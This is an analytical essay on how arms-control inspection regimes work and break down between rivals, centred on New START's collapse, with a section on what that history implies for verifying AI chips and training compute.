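# How inspection regimes break down between rivals, and what that means for verifying AI compute

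## What inspection regimes do and how they end

An inspection regime is the set of declarations, notifications, visits, sensors and meetings that parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance. Most well-known regimes are for arms control. American and Russian officers counted warheads at each other's missile bases, European governments photographed their neighbors' territory from the air, and international inspectors still visit chemical plants worldwide. Several of these arrangements stopped working when relations between the parties worsened, some overnight and others over more than a decade. This history is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers have proposed similar checks on the chips and data centers used for advanced systems.

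### The working parts

The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. The process starts with the agreement's wording, because nobody can count warheads until the parties have agreed on what counts as one. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on December 31, 2012. They did not agree on a definition of such a warhead or on a limit before that date, so for ten years neither side had anything to comply with.

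Under a precisely worded agreement, each party declares what it has and where it keeps it. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, required a full exchange of data every six months and a notification of any change in between. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports over 2,300 notifications in the first fifteen months. The two sides sent one, for example, every time a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Declarations are useful even from a government that lies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a state which reports its missiles base by base has to tell a much more detailed lie than one which reports a single total, and that a visit to a single base can expose it.

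States check declarations first with their national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. These supplied most of the information in American and Russian verification, and both countries would have run them without any treaty. A treaty adds a promise not to interfere with the other side's sensors or hide things from them. States can count silos and submarines by satellite, but counting the warheads under a missile's nose cone requires an on-site inspection.

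A routine inspection is a visit made under a standing schedule or quota, not prompted by an accusation. New START gave each side 18 a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Much of the work is simple. Baker's list of inspectors' methods in nuclear arms control includes looking, counting and using a tape measure. The American Chemical Society describes routine visits to chemical sites as "cooperative events", in which the team checks the contents of a declaration.

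Routine inspections cover sites that the host has declared, so they can miss secret ones. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons at secret facilities while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were checking the declared ones. Challenge inspections, which one party demands when it suspects another of a violation, are meant to close this gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives every member the right to demand one at any location on another member's territory. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees the convention, can block the inspection only if a three-quarters majority finds, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly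 out of scope. Under the same article, members should try talking first, and a state has ten days to answer a request for clarification.

Managed access rules let inspectors check one thing at a site while the host keeps its other secrets hidden. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile to hide their design, provided that inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons, but the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

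The parties take disputes about carrying out the agreement to a standing body called a consultative commission. New START's commission had to meet at least twice a year. If talks fail, the state with the complaint can adjust its own forces in response or, in the extreme case, leave the agreement.

The Congressional Research Service describes the judgment that another country has cheated as more political than technical. The data always contain some ambiguity, and no treaty is completely verifiable. In the 1970s American officials therefore asked for "adequate" verification, meaning high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which was also supposed to catch smaller breaches that mattered only politically, although the two standards were much alike in testimony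 to the Senate. Both depend on warning time, the time between the first sign of a violation and the point where it can no longer be answered. A regime's main task is to detect large violations in time for a response, and it can be good enough even if it misses small ones.

### How a regime stops

An agreement can stop working long before it legally ends. The least formal way this happens is that one party keeps inspectors out but leaves the rest of the agreement in place. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, describes one case. The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections under the treaty during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, Russia refused, even though the treaty had remained in force throughout.

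Suspension means stopping some or all obligations while the agreement formally stays in force. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The right to suspend is often disputed, and the US State Department called Russia's step "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Nine months later the United States, on different grounds, suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons on the continent. Sullivan argued in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023) that Russia's withdrawal from the treaty and its war against Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the parties had agreed to be bound. NATO announced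 that its members in the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary".

Withdrawal means leaving an agreement for good, usually after a notice period. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, President Putin signed the law taking Russia out of the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on unarmed observation flights, in June 2021, and the exit took effect on December 18 that year. A government that has withdrawn has to join again if it wants to return, whereas it could end a suspension by reversing its own decision.

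A treaty can expire without anyone deciding to end it. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia used that extension in 2021, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that the two countries had lived for half a year without arms control.

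Finally, an agreement can formally continue when there is little or nothing left to inspect. Open Skies still has 32 member states, all represented on a commission that meets in Vienna, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's page *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. But the members' aircraft can no longer fly over the United States or Russia.

A regime may go through several of these stages. Russia suspended its part in the CFE treaty in 2007, announced in 2015 that it would no longer attend the consultative group, and withdrew in 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). How long that regime lasted depends on which of these dates counts as its end, and they span 16 years.

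### Three measures of durability

A regime's durability, meaning how long it keeps working, is better measured in three ways than in one. Legal force is whether the agreement still binds the parties. Working inspections are visits or flights that actually take place. Observed limits are the caps and bans that the parties follow in practice, whether or not they are legally binding. The table applies these measures to five regimes, including the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions.

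| Regime | Legal force | Working inspections | Observed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2011 to February 2026 | None since the 2020 halt | No breakout detected, but warhead numbers unconfirmed in the last years |
| Open Skies | Since 2002; 32 of 34 parties remain | No flights over the United States or Russia since their exits | None to observe: the treaty caps no weapons |
| Conventional forces (CFE) | Since 1992; Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended | None in Russia after its 2007 suspension | NATO members stayed bound until 2023, Russia did not |
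| Iran deal | US exit in 2018; UN sanctions restored in 2025 | Iran cut back inspectors' access in 2021 | Iran exceeded its enrichment limits from 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | 200 industry inspections in 2025 | Broken in Syria; banned use of a riot control agent indicated in Ukraine |

The parts of an inspection regime fail in different orders. Under New START, inspections stopped first and the treaty's legal obligations ended last. In Iran, the limits failed first, while inspectors were still in the country to report that it had exceeded them.

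The entries in the last column are also only as reliable as the inspections behind them. The State Department never detected a Russian breakout from New START's central limits, but without visits to the bases it could not confirm the number of warheads either. In January 2025 it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would keep to its limits for as long as the United States did. If both governments do so, they will be observing the limits with no treaty in force and no inspections to check compliance.

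Under the chemical weapons convention, by contrast, inspections are going ahead, but they reveal little about places the inspectors do not visit. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, met its full target for industry visits in 2025, in 39 countries. The same statement covers attacks by Syria's former government and battlefield samples from Ukraine containing CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. Undeclared weapons are also still turning up. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared Syrian aerial bombs in August.

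An inspection regime can be good at catching cheating and still end. Baker found no known major detection failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of three treaties that have now ended: the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1991 START treaty and New START.

### How common verification has been

A minority of arms control agreements include real inspections, and most of those are recent. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) grades the oversight in 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The top grade is verified compliance, where an outside body has rights of access and can confirm what states declare. In the next grade, states report on themselves and nobody checks. In the one below that, parties can only raise concerns. Nearly 40%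 of the agreements fall into the lowest grade, which has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The count came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and is best treated as a rough indication. Its categories are loosely applied. Wan and colleagues define verified compliance by the presence of an independent body, yet they include New START, under which the two rivals inspected each other. They also list the strategic arms talks of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although the resulting agreements relied on satellites and involved no on-site inspection. The broad pattern still fits the Congressional Research Service's account. Intrusive inspection on American and Soviet soil began only with the 1987 missile treaty, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld,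 then US defense secretary, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty.

### AI chips, training runs and data centers

Developers train a modern AI model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well. One complete process of this kind is called a training run. The processing it requires is called compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ordinary processors are too slow for the largest runs, so developers use specialized AI chips that do many calculations at once. They connect thousands of these chips, or tens of thousands or more for the biggest models, in data centers, which are large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. After training, the same kind of chip runs the model for its users.

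States that want to limit such systems, or at least have warning of what a rival is building, would look at compute because it is the part they can count. Software and data can be copied in minutes and carried out on a drive, whereas chips are physical objects that stay in known buildings unless someone moves them. Nuclear inspectors similarly concentrate on uranium and plutonium, because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker considers rules such as a halt to training once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. Mechanisms built into the chips would check compliance, and inspectors would confirm that these mechanisms are present and intact. Baker argues that the main foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before, if engineers first develop inspection methods that protect the owners'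 secrets and states start with a limited system they can extend. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear material gives off radiation, which makes it unusually easy to trace, and chips do not. The scheme also fails if developers can do the same work on ordinary commercial chips, and any threshold set in FLOP needs regular revision because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model requires.

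## Why a rival admits inspectors, and when it stops

Two rivals that arm against each other often end up with much the same balance of power as if both had held back, but with less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to avoid this expense. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete. A state can make its compliance visible by admitting inspectors, and cheating would be pointless if they could go anywhere at any time.

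Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. A team that confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors need enough access to confirm compliance without exposing the inspected state's weaknesses, and often no such level of access exists.

### The bargain as a model

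Coe and Vaynman model this as a game between two states, one that may arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state can offer a division of whatever the two are disputing, or it can end the game with a costly step such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still secretly invest in weapons. If the investment fails, the state has to try again and risk detection again.

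Without a deal, the second state arms and stays closed. In a deal, the watching state rewards restraint with better offers and withdraws them if it detects cheating. When national technical means and spies detect cheating well enough, the two sides need no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and it is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here S is the joint value of having a deal rather than none, G is how much better off the cheater would be with new weapons than if it were caught, and c is the cost of trying to build them. The chance that an attempt succeeds within one round is λ, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

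An open deal, with inspectors, has a higher τ but must meet a second condition. The watching state could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and the inspected state could shut them out and then arm. If these two options together are worth more than the total the states have to share, at least one side does better by breaking the deal. The first condition therefore sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum. No deal is possible when the minimum is above the maximum.

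Two of the results are surprising. The first is that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could increase access until detection was good enough. The second comes from the proofs in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix. When there is no deal, the closed state stays closed so that its rival cannot use what it would see. It isn't trying to hide its arming, since both players already know that it will arm.

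### An illustration in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and the example is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's game. Suppose that restraint saves each of two rivals 10. Let a be the level of access, from 0 for none to 1 for complete access. Undetected cheating by the other side costs each of them 12(1 − a), and the secrets they expose cost k·a, where k stands for the harm a rival could do with what it sees. Each side's net gain is

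10 − 12(1 − a) − ka = (12 − k)a − 2

| Access level a | Net gain if k = 4 | Net gain if k = 8 | Net gain if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

With k = 4, the bargain yields a positive gain at any access level above 0.25. With k = 8, the access level must exceed 0.5, and with k of 10 or more the gain is never positive.

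Suppose the two sides settle on a = 0.5 when k is 4, so that each gains 2. Relations then worsen, each side begins to fear that the other's inspectors are collecting targets, and k rises to 10. The same visits now leave each side worse off by 1 than it would be with no agreement, even though neither has cheated and the inspectors are as good at detecting cheating as before.

A less revealing method can restore the bargain. If an instrument detects just as much but exposes only two-fifths of the secrets, the effective k falls from 10 back to 4 and the threshold returns to 0.25. Better satellites can instead make a closed deal possible, with no inspectors. If they cut the loss from undetected cheating at zero access from 12 to 9, restraint is worth 1 without any access.

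This example is linear, so more access always helps as long as k is below 12, and no ceiling on access appears. In practice, the last rooms to open are probably the most sensitive. If the loss from exposure were 12a² instead of ka, the gain would be positive only when a is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three very different rivalries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. Following Gregory Koblentz, they attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own survival. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without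 learning how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with this office or to palaces. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This conclusion goes further than the evidence because it assumes that verified disarmament would have satisfied the American government.

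Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The naval treaties therefore had no inspections, and held back competition until the mid-1930s. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried about what France would think, because France was relying on a British guarantee against Germany.

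The Cold War evidence is mixed. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missiles and bombers, but in the early 1970s they concluded SALT I, a similar agreement with no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the spy satellites that had arrived in between. But they also say the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. And by the time of SALT I, Soviet missiles had moved into silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets. Satellites were probably necessary for SALT I, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

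The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better test. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realized that Soviet teams would have the same rights in American plants. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have asked to see a cereal factory. One Soviet plant made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had also made the SS-20, which it banned. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Like the less revealing method in the illustration, it showed which missile was inside and little else. Even so, the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

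The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This does not mean the trade-off explains 40% of failed negotiations. Coe and Vaynman also picked the cases themselves.

### Technologies that resist inspection

The severity of the trade-off also depends on what the parties want to limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on an account by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who rate technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access, which raises the floor. When a technology is widely used, each visit exposes more unrelated secrets, which lowers the ceiling.

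| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several agreements | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, later space technology: almost no agreements |

The two political scientists examined 24 technologies and 29 episodes. Nuclear technology shows why it matters how closely a technology is integrated with the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The same enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so only inspectors inside the plant can tell which. But nuclear plants are few and stand apart from both the wider economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy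 Agency for industrial espionage. The officials mentioned a risk only to nuclear technology, and West Germany accepted inspections.

Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and commercial firms depended on satellites. The superpowers failed to agree on a ban in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the only agreement in this group, has serious verification problems.

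Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same group, while Daley places large training clusters in between, because they are physical installations that use a lot of power. The dataset cannot settle this because it leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it contains no cases of states trying to limit chips.

### Domestic upheaval as an opening

The trade-off helps explain why arms control agreements are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The trade-off does little to explain why an agreement appears in a particular year. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when domestic political change in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect.

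A government that is, say, 90% certain its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a new leader or mass protests bring that figure closer to 50%, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring in case the old fears were right. Vaynman calls this path risking. In hedging, two states start out trusting each other's restraint and can do without a formal agreement. When upheaval makes them less certain, they adopt one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

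To test this, Vaynman built the Adversarial Agreements Dataset, which records what information each agreement requires the parties to share. She measures upheaval by changes of executive or cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. In the dissertation behind the book, Vaynman (2014) used data for 1816 to 2007 and found that both kinds made agreements more likely after controlling for other influences. Their effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had regarded each other before.

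The book's case studies cover both paths. The 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan was a hedge that followed changes of leadership in both countries and a modest improvement in relations. Egypt and Israel took a risk with their 1979 peace treaty, after food riots in Egypt and the election of Menachem Begin in Israel. The other two cases are the 2015 Iran deal, which followed Hassan Rouhani's election, and the 1987 missile treaty. Both sides had doubts before the missile treaty. American officials could not tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev meant to cooperate, and his advisers were studying how much scandal and lost midterm elections had weakened Ronald Reagan.

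The missile treaty is thus cited as evidence for two explanations, the scanner and the upheaval. Both could be right, but the case cannot show how much each contributed. Upheavals are far more common than arms control agreements, so most upheavals must end without one.

### From rare agreements to broken ones

Both theories are about how agreements begin. In the 2019 game the payoffs stay fixed as long as nobody acquires new weapons, so a deal worth making in the first round stays worth making. Explaining decay requires letting the payoffs change, as k does in the illustration. We would then expect access to stop when hostility rises, even without a violation, and the most sensitive sites to close first. We would also expect a state that intends to arm to expel inspectors beforehand, so that its rival cannot use fresh information from them in a response. Vaynman's argument suggests that access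 would also stop once a state that was unsure about its rival becomes certain it is hostile, because the state then has no reason to take the risk.

The breakdowns only partly fit the game. Russia kept inspectors out under New START while promising to respect the limits, much as the trade-off would suggest. Iran exceeded its enrichment limits while inspectors were watching and cut their access later. The game doesn't explain this, because an observed breach brings punishment without the benefit of surprise. A refusal is also hard to interpret from outside, because a government may refuse inspectors either because it fears espionage or because it has begun to cheat. Washington guessed wrong about Iraq.

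Another weakness is that the game treats each state as a single actor. When the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, debated inspections in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor condition of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political members outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman report that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later described the resistance as mostly an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Part of the harm from exposure was therefore embarrassment for generals. A change in who decides can make that harm count for more or less, even if the military facts stay the same.

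Coe and Vaynman argue against domestic explanations on the grounds that, without the trade-off, governments could accept as much monitoring as their most skeptical officials wanted. Their argument holds only if the skeptics have a fixed standard, and opponents of an agreement can keep raising theirs. Daley points to the test ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about tolerable risk. The United States also at times demanded inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad.

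Rivals also do not always want the limits. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, because that is cheaper. But that state would still need a rival willing to agree to give up parity. The payoffs in their game also do not allow inspections to change how rivals see each other, which is central to models of trust and reassurance.

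The game has only two players, so it leaves out the ally whose reaction worried Britain. It also leaves out a neutral inspectorate, although Coe and Vaynman discuss one as a remedy. In principle, a third party that reported only whether a state was complying would remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason to suspect infiltration after the CIA's use of the inspection teams.

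## New START: inspections blocked while the treaty stayed in force

For nine years, New START worked much as its negotiators had intended. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries met these limits by the February 5, 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. The treaty remained in force for almost six more years, during which most of its other checks stopped too.

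### The working system

New START was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how this worked. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. They could do this up to ten times a year, so a false declaration always risked exposure.

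Inspectors also used the visits to check the twice-yearly data, which included each side's total of deployed warheads and the number at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier. By February 1, 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law. They had also made 42 data exchanges and held 19 meetings of the consultative commission. All the inspections took place before the pandemic, so the two sides had used almost all of their joint quota of 36 a year until then. The notifications averaged nearly six a day over twelve years.

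### The pandemic pause

The two governments jointly decided to halt inspections. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that they began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but could not agree on one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off a separate dialogue on strategic stability, and Western governments imposed sanctions and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft.

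In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the joint pause and said it was ready to host Russian inspectors. On August 8 it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, and within a day Russia had exempted all its sites from inspection.

### Who blocked whom

Russia relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that lets a party temporarily exempt sites from inspection. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) acknowledges that such exemptions are for exceptional cases and for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty". The ministry argued that restarting inspections on American terms would be one-sided, because Russian inspectors faced travel obstacles that American inspectors did not. Normal flights between the two countries had ended, American allies had closed their airspace to the planes that carried Russian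 inspectors, and transit countries had tightened their visa rules. The ministry also pointed to more than 120,000 new COVID-19 cases a day in the United States. It called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it once the two sides had solved these problems.

The US State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) rejects this account. According to the report, sanctions did not prevent Russia from inspecting, because its inspectors had the visas they needed and could travel by viable routes on their own aircraft or on commercial flights. American officials also argued that the exemption clause applies when particular conditions at a site make an inspection difficult, whereas Russia had exempted every site without naming any such condition.

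The American reading of the clause is stronger, because exempting every site at once leaves the other side with no right to inspect, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's purposes. The argument about travel is harder to judge. Russia had a real grievance about airspace, and the State Department did not say which routes it considered viable. But Russia never tested the American offer. Its last notice that it was sending an inspection team was dated February 25, 2020, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

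Russia's reasons also changed. In its August 2022 statement, it cited travel, health and equal treatment. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) recounts that by February 2023 Moscow was calling American requests for inspections "insane". Russia said that Ukraine had tried to strike the same bases with American technical and intelligence help. This objection is a direct example of the transparency-security trade-off. The State Department replied that the treaty gave both sides the means to protect inspected sites. Russia's fear may have been genuine, but by then Russia had already kept inspectors out for six months on other grounds.

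### From a postponed meeting to a suspended treaty

The consultative commission, which handles such disputes, had not met since October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. The two sides scheduled a session in Cairo for late November 2022, with inspections on the agenda. Russia pulled out on November 28, the day before the session was due to start. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, cited technical disagreements and the war in Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reported. He insisted this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement".

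Under the treaty's protocol, a session must take place within 45 days of the date proposed for it. That gave Russia until about mid-January 2023, but it refused to set a new date. At the end of that month, the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused inspections and missed the 45-day deadline. It did not accuse Russia of having too many warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* explains that "noncompliance" is the mildest of three terms. A noncompliant state often has a clear way to return to compliance, whereas a "material breach" goes against the purpose of the treaty. Russia could have returned to compliance by admitting inspectors and attending a meeting. Its foreign ministry answered that concessions would be inappropriate until Washington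 gave up its "hostile policy".

On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and formal notice followed a week later. He said Russia would resume participating only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so the United States considered Russia still bound by it.

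The Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a material breach. One of its complaints, already years old, concerned 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had converted them so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, which brought it under the treaty's limits, but Russia said it had no way to confirm the conversions. The State Department answered that it had exhibited the converted items as the treaty required and had agreed to extra voluntary measures for the launch tubes. Russia also had the right to inspect them, so the halt in inspections prolonged a dispute that inspections might have narrowed. The ministry also argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed since the treaty was signed, as the United States later did about the conventional forces treaty.

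### The American countermeasures

The United States stopped meeting some of its New START obligations to Russia as a "countermeasure", rather than suspending the treaty in return. International law allows countermeasures to bring another state back into compliance, provided they are proportionate and reversible.

The United States first responded on March 30, 2023, by withholding its twice-yearly data after confirming that Russia would not send its own. In May it still published its totals of 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers. On June 1 it stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its weapons. It also stopped providing telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews and the standing clearances for their planes. The State Department had said in March that nothing prevented Russia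 from inspecting American bases, but from June these revocations did.

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the steps would keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow. They did, but Russia did not return to compliance, and each country afterward knew less about the other's forces.

### What stopped and what survived

| Part of the regime | When it stopped | How |
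|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | March 2020 | Joint pause, then Russia's exemption in August 2022 and the US visa ban in June 2023 |
| Consultative commission | After October 2021 | Russia postponed the November 2022 session and set no new date |
| Data exchanges | After September 2022 | Russia withheld its data in March 2023 and the United States followed |
| Notifications | February 28, 2023 (Russia); June 1, 2023 (United States) | Suspension, then countermeasure |
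| Pledge not to interfere with satellites | February 5, 2026 | Expiry; the satellites still operate |
| Numerical limits | February 5, 2026 | Expiry; Russia says it still observes them |
| Notices of missile launches and major exercises | Still in use in 2023; launch notices continued in 2026 | Separate agreements of 1988 and 1989 |

The parts of the treaty that required people to travel or meet stopped first. Remote reporting continued until the suspension. Launch notices continued after the treaty ended because the two countries had agreed to them separately, decades before. The loss of the pledge not to interfere with satellites may matter more than it appears to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts could suspect an attack is under way.

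### Counting warheads from a distance

Russia's last declaration under the treaty, for September 1, 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The United States then became less sure of the real number each year. In January 2023 the State Department had "less confidence" in Russian declarations but thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022. According to NTI, the department could not confirm in three consecutive reports that Russia had kept to the warhead limit. In one of them, the report on 2024, it found that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number.

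In that report, the US State Department also expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, and it found no threat to American national security and no strategic imbalance. The last declared total was so close to 1,550 warheads that Russia could have slightly exceeded the limit without a deliberate build-up. For example, the warheads on a submarine's missiles stop counting toward the limit when the navy unloads the missiles for long-term maintenance, and count again when the missiles go back. Notifications would have recorded such changes.

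According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the estimate for 2024 relied on national technical means. These still met the "adequate" standard of the 1970s, because they would probably have revealed a militarily significant violation. They could not show whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit, and the State Department conceded that even full inspections and data would not have removed all doubt. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits but refused to discuss the American concerns.

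The uncertainty is likely to grow as the 2022 figures age. Both countries can put stored warheads back on existing missiles and bombers ("uploading"). The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates will go from narrow figures to a range of possibilities. He expects military commanders to respond by asking for more weapons.

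### The offer to keep the limits

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires."

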